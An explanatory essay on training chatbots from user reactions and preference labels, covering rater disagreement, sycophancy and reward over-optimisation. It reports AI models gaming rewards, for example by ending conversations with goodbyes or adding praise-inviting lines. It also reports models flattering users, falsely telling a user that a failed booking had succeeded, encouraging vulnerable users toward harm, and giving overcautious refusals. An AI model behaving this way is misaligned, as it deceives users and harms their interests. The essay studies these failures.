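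Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, looked for disagreement among raters. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries and gave them no definition of a good answer. The participants talked to 21 language models about anything they liked, something important to them, and something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

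In a survey beforehand, most participants agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided over whether value alignment mattered. Its average score was 54, with ratings spread widely on both sides.

The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the US than overall, Llama 7B was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. The ranking also depended on the subject. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but not in open conversations, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Some of these shifts may be noise, because the top ten also changed between random samples of 100 people. People in different regions may also have asked about different things, but participants still disagreed when they asked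 nearly the same question. One cluster of messages asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven non-religious people.

No model came close to satisfying everyone. In the US sample, the most popular model won only 45% of the time against three others chosen at random. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for the whole US sample. Groups of 100 white participants chose models that suited the whole sample at least as well as those chosen by representative groups of 100. But these models suited non-white participants less well, which average satisfaction across the sample would not show.

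PRISM's participants were mostly white, Western and educated, so they are not a representative sample of the world's population. The researchers also told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer.

### What annotators are asked to judge

Instructions can change a label as much as the choice of labeller can. One developer might ask labellers which answer they would rather receive, while another might ask which answer treats everyone involved fairly. The same person could choose different answers under these two instructions, so the label reflects the developer's values as well as the labeller's.

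Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, use the example of a chatbot that can write copyrighted short stories. Most users might say they would enjoy having one. But those answers are only about the users' own enjoyment, so collecting more of them would not settle whether the chatbot should exist once the original writers' interests are also considered.

Weighting all votes equally can be a poor rule even when everyone answers the right question. Standard RLHF ranks answers by Borda count, which gives no extra weight to the people an answer could hurt. If most labellers don't recognise an antisemitic trope, their votes will train the reward model to treat it as harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest recruiting the people most exposed to a harm to judge it, or giving some groups a veto, such as copyright holders in the example above. Developers using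 RLHF can make either change because they decide whom to ask. Developers who rely on users' replies can reweight them, but they get no replies from people who never use the chatbot.

### Whose conversations supply the replies

The replies a model predicts depend on whose conversations it learned from. The two main public collections are LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users came to test and compare models, and WildChat, whose users accepted logging in return for free access. Both lack people who pay for a private service or avoid chatbots altogether.

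When Liu and colleagues read examples from these logs, they found that users tended to praise a chatbot for going along with an improper request, which is a reason for caution in treating praise as a reward. In LMSYS, many of the users who gave praise were trying to get past the model's safety training and used praise to encourage the model to go further. The researchers also compared the toxicity of user messages. They used GPT-4o-mini to find praise and complaints, then took 1,000 messages from each collection whose answers drew praise, 1,000 whose answers drew complaints, and 1,000 at random, and scored them with Perspective API. In both collections, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the random ones.

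The difference was small, and GPT-4o-mini misses much of the feedback in these logs. Perspective API also scores the wording of a message, so it can rate a rude but harmless question as more toxic than a polite request for help with fraud. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were also the best written on average, so much of the praise probably followed good answers to demanding questions. Still, a reward based on praise would count praised answers to improper requests as successes.

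The models refused fewer than 3% of requests in either collection, and refusals were about as common before praise and before complaints as in the random sample. Users may leave after a refusal instead of complaining, so the logs could miss their objections.

### Values missing from FLR's replies

In FLR, the values also depend on who writes the replies. None of the 60 replies in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* concerns truth, safety or the answer's effect on anyone else. After answer E, the user is likely to send something like "That's exactly what I needed." After F, "That's not what I asked you to do" is more likely. A model may predict these replies correctly, but the resulting reward favours E.

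The same replies would count against a chatbot that refused to help someone track a partner's phone, because a refusal doesn't follow the user's instructions. They could also count against an honest "I don't know".

However, the published tests show little damage to safety or accuracy. The next table lists scores before and after training on plain FLR's preference pairs. GPT-4 gave the ratings, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

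| Measure | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after | Qwen2-7B, before | Qwen2-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, out of 5 | 4.73 | 4.71 | 4.60 | 4.61 |
| Factual accuracy, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.57 | 3.61 | 3.64 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% | 48.1% |
| Insight, out of 5 | 3.08 | 3.24 | 3.13 | 3.47 |
| Conciseness, out of 5 | 3.69 | 3.23 | 4.01 | 3.64 |

Both models had already been through safety training, and most of the prompts were probably ordinary requests, so the new training had few chances to reward a harmful answer. Conciseness fell the most. None of the 60 replies is a complaint that an answer is too long, but several are complaints that it is dry, plain or mechanical. The list may therefore have encouraged longer answers, although training on preference pairs often lengthens answers with other rewards too.

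### Can more replies fill the gap?

A developer could add replies about the missing values, such as "You were right not to help me with that." But this sentence only makes sense after a refusal, so it becomes more likely after any refusal, justified or not. The log-probabilities below are invented.

| Request | After a refusal | After help | Points in favour of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track a partner's phone | −15 | −21 | 6 |
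| Delete inactive accounts | −18 | −21 | 3 |

The new reply favours refusal in both cases, though less strongly for the harmless request. Suppose the existing replies count 4 points against any refusal. The chatbot then earns 2 points more for refusing to track the phone than for agreeing, and 1 point more for helping with the database than for refusing, so the reward favours the right answer both times. If the existing replies counted only 2 points against a refusal, the chatbot would earn more by refusing both requests, and if they counted 7, it would earn more by helping with both. The developer therefore has to balance the replies using labels, which are examples where the right answer is already known.

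Replies about honesty, such as "That's not true", depend on what the user knows. Someone who knows an answer is false would naturally reply this way, but a user who believes a misconception is more likely to do so after a correct answer. A reward based on accurate predictions of users' replies would therefore penalise the correction.

The reply could instead come from someone else. For example, the prompt could present the next message as coming from the partner who received the draft, and the reward could compare the likelihoods of "Thank you for being honest with me" and "How could you send me this?" For claims, the reply could come from a fact-checker. This would at least include the partner's reaction in the reward, with only a small change to the prompt. But the developer would have to decide whose reactions to include for each request, and nobody appears to have tested the idea.

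Experiments with LLM judges suggest that telling a judge to reward a good value can train a model to agree with users when it shouldn't. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge reward flattery, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They wrote grading instructions that emphasised each value and others that played it down, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the judge's scores. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasised values agreed with users inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than the others. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions. The effect is modest, and the researchers had searched for values that would cause trouble. Still, it shows how a well-meant reply such as "Thank you for being so supportive" could reward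 answer E.

### Politeness and complaint across cultures

People also differ in how they express dissatisfaction. Some complain bluntly, while others hint at the problem, apologise for explaining it badly or say nothing. If these habits vary between languages or cultures, a chatbot that learns from complaints will serve some groups better than others. Suppose two groups are each unhappy with 30% of answers, but one complains about half of these and the other about a tenth. The first group complains about 15% of all answers and the second about 3%, so the first supplies five times as many corrections per conversation.

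FLR's English replies are mostly direct, such as "You're really boring." A user who would instead write "Sorry, maybe I wasn't clear" might be very unlikely to send any of the 30 complaints after any answer, so small differences between the complaints' probabilities might reveal little about that user's satisfaction. A literal translation wouldn't fix this. The published FLR results are not broken down by language or country, so we can't tell from them how much this matters.

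PRISM doesn't settle the question either, because everyone took part in English and rated answers with a slider. Kirk and colleagues also point out that ratings on such a scale are harder to compare between people than rankings are. Comparisons have an advantage here because even a very polite labeller who rates everything highly has to choose between A and B. A useful test of replies would be to collect choices and natural follow-ups from the same people in several languages, then measure how well each group's follow-ups predict its choices.

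### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Training on preference labels can make a model sycophantic if labellers prefer answers that agree with the user.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether labellers prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, using 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the labellers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Labellers also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

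In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and one that explained the mistake. These workers were not the users themselves and couldn't look anything up. They usually preferred the explanation, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher for 45% of the hardest ones. When the other answer corrected the user without an explanation, the model scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time.

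Later work suggests that the average preference for agreement is weak. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to rate how much each answer in three sets of human comparisons agreed with the user. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more or less than the other answer did.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
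| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment, from five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

Some of this preference is reasonable, since a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. Cases where the user is wrong are more informative. For mistaken claims about morality or relationships, as in the example of the partner's messages, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data. In Community Alignment it was −2.3 points, so annotators there slightly favoured answers that agreed less. The datasets differed in their people, prompts and instructions, so it isn't clear which of these caused the contrast.

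A reward model that favors agreement only weakly on average can still favor it on many individual prompts. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

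They also work out when labels lead to a reward that favours agreement. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels, which answer the reward favours depends on the average log-odds of the agreeing answer beating the correcting one, so a narrow majority for agreement may not be enough. Suppose agreeing answers win 56% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% in the tenth. They win most of the votes overall, but the strong preference for correction in the tenth pair outweighs the weak preferences for agreement in the other nine. The average log-odds is −0.08, so the reward slightly favours correction.

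### Why a pleased reply has the same bias

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how people respond to a chatbot that takes their side. In one experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half the chatbots endorsed the participant's actions about as readily as commercial models do, and the others did not.

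Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers 9% higher on average, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain this. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in a later version of the study, published in *Science*, which has three experiments with 2,405 participants.

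People gave these ratings after a conversation rather than in follow-ups during it. But if people rate a flattering answer higher, they are probably also more likely to thank the chatbot for it. A model trained on conversations could learn this pattern, and FLR would then reward flattery even if no real user saw the answer. The FLR experiments did not measure sycophancy.

Users' replies may encourage sycophancy even more than labels do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the prompt's mistake. A developer can avoid this with labels by giving the prompt to an independent labeller, but a follow-up always comes from the person who wrote the request.

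Nobody has tested the conjecture directly. It fits the larger differences in Anthropic's data, where labellers judged answers as if they had written the requests, and in Chatbot Arena, where voters judged answers to their own requests. It also fits the finding that crowdworkers usually preferred answers that corrected somebody else's misconception. However, having the same person write the request and judge the answer improves the feedback when that person uses their own knowledge to challenge a wrong answer.

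### The case for annotators and the case for users

Annotators can apply a standard that the user does not want to apply. If a user describes a quarrel with their partner, for example, annotators have no stake in it, can follow guidelines that protect the partner, and can take time over a difficult case. The developer can choose annotators for their expertise or their exposure to a particular harm, and can publish the guidelines for others to criticise.

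Users know what they are trying to achieve. A labeller may prefer the calm message in F without knowing that the partner has been violent and the user is planning to leave. The user can explain this in the next message. PRISM also supports this side, because if no model is the first choice of even half the sample, a single pooled standard will often give people answers they didn't want.

Personalisation could meet that demand, but it can also increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages that invited agreement with a doubtful claim. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Adding a conversation with a different person also raised it, while long neutral text lowered it slightly. Knowing who the user is may therefore be only part of the cause. The models received the profiles and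 conversations in their prompts, and training on a user's replies might have a different effect.

### Are preferences values?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating either kind of signal as a record of people's values. A preference only ranks two options. A labeller might choose F out of respect for the partner's privacy, a dislike of angry messages or a belief that calm messages work better. These reasons would lead to different choices if, say, the messages had revealed a crime, but the label is the same for all three. People may also find two options good in such different ways that neither is better, yet they aren't equally good. A forced choice hides this, and a reward function can't represent it because it gives every answer a number.

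They argue that a chatbot should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on these standards. A good assistant would respect the user's choices without pretending they are all equally wise, and would consider other people's interests.

One reply is that RLHF already works somewhat like this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that labellers usually judge answers against criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness, not by what they personally want. On this view, labels are evidence about a standard, and treating them as the goal is a mistake. The paper also accepts a single reward for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people will usually trade one consideration against another.

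A user's follow-up message often includes the reason that a preference label leaves out. For example, "Too harsh, I still want us to live together" explains far more than a click on F. Methods that learn from the content of real messages can use that explanation, but FLR can't.

The proposed alternative still requires somebody to collect and combine people's judgements, because people disagree about what a good assistant would do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would look for rules that everyone affected could accept, which gives a minority more protection than adding up votes. Such a rule could protect the partner, who appears in neither signal. But before a model could learn from it, a developer would have to turn it into labels, grading instructions or scripted replies, and check the results against people's judgements of particular answers.

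## What happens when a model is trained hard on each signal

A reward can rank ordinary answers well and still be a bad target for training. Developers usually check it on answers from a policy that has not yet trained on it. Training then moves the policy towards the answers with the highest scores, including those that the reward overrates. Suppose a reward model slightly favours short, tidy commands. This bias hardly matters when the model scores a handful of answers, but a policy that tries thousands may settle on `DELETE FROM users`, which deletes every row in the table. Over-optimisation is the stage at which further training still raises the measured reward but lowers the quality that the reward was meant to measure.

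### How true quality rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect systematically. Asking people to judge answers at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models while tracking the scores from both the smaller models and the 6-billion-parameter model.

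They used reinforcement learning and also a simpler method, best-of-$n$, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The true reward, counted from zero at the start, closely followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

$\alpha$ sets how quickly quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gains erode. Their values depend on the reward model and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted later results for $n$ up to 60,000.

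With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, reinforcement learning would give these results:

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.78 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.07 |

The smaller reward model's own score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so a policy could be trained against them for longer before its quality fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy started out better and gained less from training, but its quality peaked at about the same distance from its starting point as a smaller policy's.

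A fall in true quality requires a pattern that held in the labelled answers but stops holding as the policy moves away from them. For example, longer answers may have been better in the labelled data, and the policy may then write answers longer than any the labellers saw. Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. If a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, true quality rises on average half as much as the score and never falls as the score rises.

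*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score answers containing apologies highly. The policy kept producing apologies until training collapsed. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) shows overtrained policies giving overcautious refusals and padding their answers to simple questions.

DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality and found that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and might have made it worse.

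These curves compare a reward model with the source of its labels. They don't measure faults in the labels themselves, such as approval of persuasive wrong answers, so training on human labels could go wrong sooner than the curves suggest.

### How much training a set of labels can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but could not find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain in true quality from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ cannot exceed

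$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among possible answers and $p$ is the share of those answers that suit a given prompt. The second limit follows from counting. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the policy has no information about the rest. If quality is normally distributed, the best of $N$ random answers is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ better than the average. No reward model can get round this limit, however well a developer trains it.

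To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and fitted better than the alternatives they tried.

In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget allows less optimisation than the labels could support, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The formula also implies that the benefit of extra labels diminishes quickly. If every answer suited every prompt, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million would raise the limit by about 9% and, at a dollar per label, cost $900,000. The relative gain would be larger with a smaller $p$.

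### Predicting a reply and steering towards it

Another weakness of rewards based on replies is that $\log p(o\mid x,y)$ can rise either because the predictor improves or because the answer $y$ changes.

Suppose users say thanks after 30% of a certain kind of answer. A predictor that assigns thanks a probability of 30% gets an average log-probability of −0.61. If it assigns 90% instead, its average falls to −1.64, because users usually do something else. The predictor is penalized for overestimating because it is scored on what users actually wrote, but a policy rewarded for the log-probability of thanks has no such penalty. If the policy finds answers after which the predictor assigns thanks a probability of 90%, its reward rises from −1.20 to −0.11. The new answers may be more useful, but they may also be more flattering or simply ask for thanks.

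Gandhi and colleagues compared two ways of training their 3-billion-parameter predictor of everyday dialogue. The first, described earlier, trained the model on the log-probability of the real next turn. In the second, the model wrote its own version of the turn, and an LLM judge scored how closely it matched the real one in meaning and information. Two annotators then chose between the model's turn and the real one without knowing which was which.

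| Training | Average log-probability of the real turn | Chosen over the real turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Log-probability, no reasoning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Log-probability, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge's score, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, and reasoning raised them further, to about 1.8 out of 2, but the model's turns became wordy and full of needless affirmations. Reasoning strengthened the effect of whichever objective the model was trained on. The judge was a 3-billion-parameter model and the KL penalty was very light, so a stronger judge might have stayed reliable for longer. The human choices matter here because the first method was both trained and tested on log-probability, which gave it an advantage on that measure.

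This success doesn't carry over to FLR, although FLR also uses log-probabilities. Gandhi and colleagues' model could not change what people had said, but a chatbot trained with FLR writes the text just before the scored reply.

The closest measured parallel comes from a different task, summarising what a service knows about a user. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one version of the reward is the log-probability of a correct label given the summary. This reward was particularly prone to hacking. The model focused its summaries on the user's activities, which made the label much easier to predict, and left out most of the information from other sources.

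### An ending that invites praise

In the earlier invented FLR example, the correct delete command A outscored the faulty command B by 1 point. Suppose the policy adds "I hope that makes perfect sense!" to B. This line repeats words from the pleased reply and encourages the user to agree.

| Answer | "That makes perfect sense!" | "That makes no sense!" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −9.0 | −12.5 | 3.5 |
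| B | −9.4 | −11.9 | 2.5 |
| B with the added line | −5.4 | −10.9 | 5.5 |

The added line raises the pleased reply by 4 points and the displeased one by only 1, so the subtraction doesn't cancel its effect as it can with a neutral "Does that help?". B now beats A by 2 points. FLR would record B as the preferred answer, and DPO would train the model to add the line and omit the condition more often. If A had the same line, it would score 6.5 and win again. The ranking is therefore most likely to be wrong early in training, when only some answers have the line. Once they all have it, the ranking recovers, but every user has to read the line.

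The two lists also differ in how much reward a policy can gain from them. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so B's pleased reply can gain at most 9.4 points. A complaint's log-probability has no lower limit, and each drop adds to the reward. A policy trained long enough might therefore gain more by making complaints nearly impossible than by earning approval. For example, it might end its answers by assuring the user that it followed every instruction.

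Nobody appears to have measured this for FLR as of December 2026. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* reports no curve of quality against training, so it doesn't show where over-optimisation would begin. A simple first test would be to add such endings to finished answers and see how far the scores move. A second would be to train a policy on the score itself and have people judge its answers at intervals.

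### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

The best evidence from real users concerns a simpler reaction, marking a message with a heart. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would do this. They chose hearts partly because users who gave them more often on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. The predictor raises the same problem of steering as a conversational-likelihood reward, though it isn't one as defined here because it learns from recorded reactions.

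Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. Even so, when Han and colleagues compared ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests. None of these versions had been trained on hearts, so the correlation might not hold for a chatbot trained on the predictor's scores.

They then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on hearts. The weights on the separate helpfulness and safety rewards stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

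| Weight on hearts | Hearts compared with baseline | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain is uncertain because hearts are rare, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%. The interval for the larger gain runs from 19% to 37%. The increases were largest in role play, relationship support and casual company. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, but the length of its answers barely changed.

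The paper describes the drop in helpfulness from 1.53 to 1.28 as a 16% loss, but percentages mean little for a score with an arbitrary zero point. If the score follows the Bradley-Terry model it was trained with, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but modest loss. The rise in safety violations is also modest, and Han and colleagues measured it on prompts meant to provoke violations.

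The increase in "bye" is the clearest case of reward hacking. Users often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The predictor learned this pattern correctly, and the policy then began ending conversations itself, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Both versions trained on hearts ended their answers with about half as many questions as the baseline. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye.

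In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the policy found answers that the reward model had misjudged. Here the predictor was broadly right, because users did give more hearts. The problem was that a heart was treated as a sign of a good answer when it often reflected a pleasant ending, so a better predictor of hearts would not have helped.

The predictor also gave low scores to some valid refusals, since people seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data with a small safety classifier, but this made little difference, so they left the data largely unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward. The predictor was also poor at distinguishing accurate answers from inaccurate ones, so they considered it useful mainly for tone and style.

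### Which reactions lead to bad behaviour

Different reactions can push a chatbot in different directions. Pang, Roller and colleagues compared several in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), using 3.1 million messages people had sent to Meta's earlier chatbot BlenderBot. For each reaction, they trained a classifier to predict whether it would follow a given message. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate messages and sent the one the classifier scored highest.

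Crowdworkers compared these messages with the original chatbot's, and GPT-3.5 checked them for bad behaviour. The first column below is the share of comparisons won minus the share lost.

| Reaction encouraged | Margin over the original | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
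| A positive reply of at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Rewarding the chatbot when users replied at all made its messages more controversial, but people did not like them any better. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot provoked users into answering. Rewarding joyful replies from users halved the share of controversial messages, but a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day.

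Picking the best of 20 is a mild form of optimisation, with a KL divergence of $\ln 20-19/20$, or about 2, by the formula Gao and colleagues use. Behaviour had already shifted at that level, and the study doesn't show what stronger optimisation would do. FLR resembles the joy signal more than the reply signal, since it rewards approval and penalises complaints. That should keep a model trained on it from provoking users, but the goodbyes in Meta's study also came from rewarding a positive reaction.

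### Users who reward harmful answers

Flattery is a more serious risk than goodbyes because preference data already contains some bias towards agreement. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users whose approval the chatbots could win by harmful means. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. In each round, it held new conversations, received ratings and trained on the best- and worst-rated answers.

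Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot began to encourage users who wanted support for taking drugs or stealing. When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, the chatbot said the booking had succeeded. It also began agreeing with extreme political opinions. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed similar changes.

In another experiment, only 2% of the users in therapy-style conversations rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The policy learned to give these users harmful encouragement while still giving the other 98% sensible advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

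Such a small group can be enough because the optimal policy in RLHF sets the probabilities of answers to each prompt separately, according to their rewards. If the model can identify the kind of user from the prompt, the best answer doesn't depend on how rare that kind is. Rarity does leave the policy fewer examples to learn from, and it hides the problem from tests that report averages. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with such users as 2% of the total scored the same as the original.

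Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the study doesn't show how many real people would reward it. They call one of their four settings unrealistic because users who follow harmful advice in it have a good experience and then rate the chatbot higher. But the 2% result means that people who reward bad behaviour need not be common for a model to learn it.

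Paid annotators are harder to target individually than users, because the policy usually has no information about which annotator will judge an answer and can only learn what works on annotators in general. A user's messages, by contrast, contain a good deal of information about the person whose reaction will become the reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related failure with an update to GPT-4o in its public chatbot. It began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and started withdrawing it four days later because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

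The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, the episode does not show how much of the effect came from the ratings. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

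The checks before release failed for a similar reason. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users' reactions were positive. If users' approval is part of the reward, a test that also measures approval can't reveal that the model has learned to please users at their own expense. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its test results are good.

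### Separate rewards and capped weights

One remedy is to combine users' reactions with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Meta's results support this only in part. The losses in helpfulness and safety were limited, but Han and colleagues trained no version on hearts alone, so we can't tell how much larger the losses would have been without the other rewards. They also used a separate set of prompts for each reward, so the helpfulness reward apparently didn't penalize needless goodbyes on the prompts used to train for hearts.

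Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score, though they left this for future work. The condition would keep an unhelpful answer from scoring well just because it is expected to get many hearts, which can happen when the two scores are combined in a weighted sum. A goodbye could still earn a reward when the user is really leaving, but not in the middle of a question.

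Giving users' reactions a lower weight is easier. Zhao and colleagues, for example, cap the weight on simulated customers' reactions at 0.5 so that completing the task still counts for more. At Meta, the version with a weight of 0.1 showed no repeated goodbyes. But its increase in hearts was about a third of the other version's, while its increase in messages containing "bye" was over 60% of the other version's. Lowering the weight therefore reduced the benefit proportionally more than the side effect. Developers also have to find the best weight through trial runs, which only help if they measure the right side effects.

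### KL penalties

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the true reward was about the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Stopping early is still useful if the developer knows when to stop, and the formula of Aouad and colleagues offers a rough guide for reward models trained on comparisons. No similar formula appears to exist for reply likelihoods, which have no labels to count.

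The KL penalty does little to prevent small habits that require little divergence from the starting model. Raising the share of messages with "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% requires a KL divergence of only about 0.017 per message, compared with about 2 for picking the best of 20 answers. Meta used a KL penalty, and the goodbyes appeared anyway. Adding a sentence that invites praise could require a similarly small divergence if the starting model already writes that sentence occasionally. Changing one word in a delete command can also require little divergence, so a penalty strong enough to prevent every harmful change would also prevent most useful ones.

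### Fresh labels

Collecting new labels as the policy changes is a more direct remedy for an outdated reward model. In the invented example above, training to a distance of 8 against one reward model gives a true reward of 1.35. If the developer stops at 4, collects new comparisons, trains a new reward model and then moves another 4, each half contributes 1.78, for a total of 3.56. This assumes, as Gao and colleagues do, that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that the distances add up. Under these assumptions, splitting the training into $k$ equal rounds adds $\beta d\ln k$ to the true reward. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction by running several rounds.

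In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a much faster cycle. The company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users and can release a new version about every five hours. In a live test, the model's edits were 2.3% more likely to stay in users' code, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.1%.

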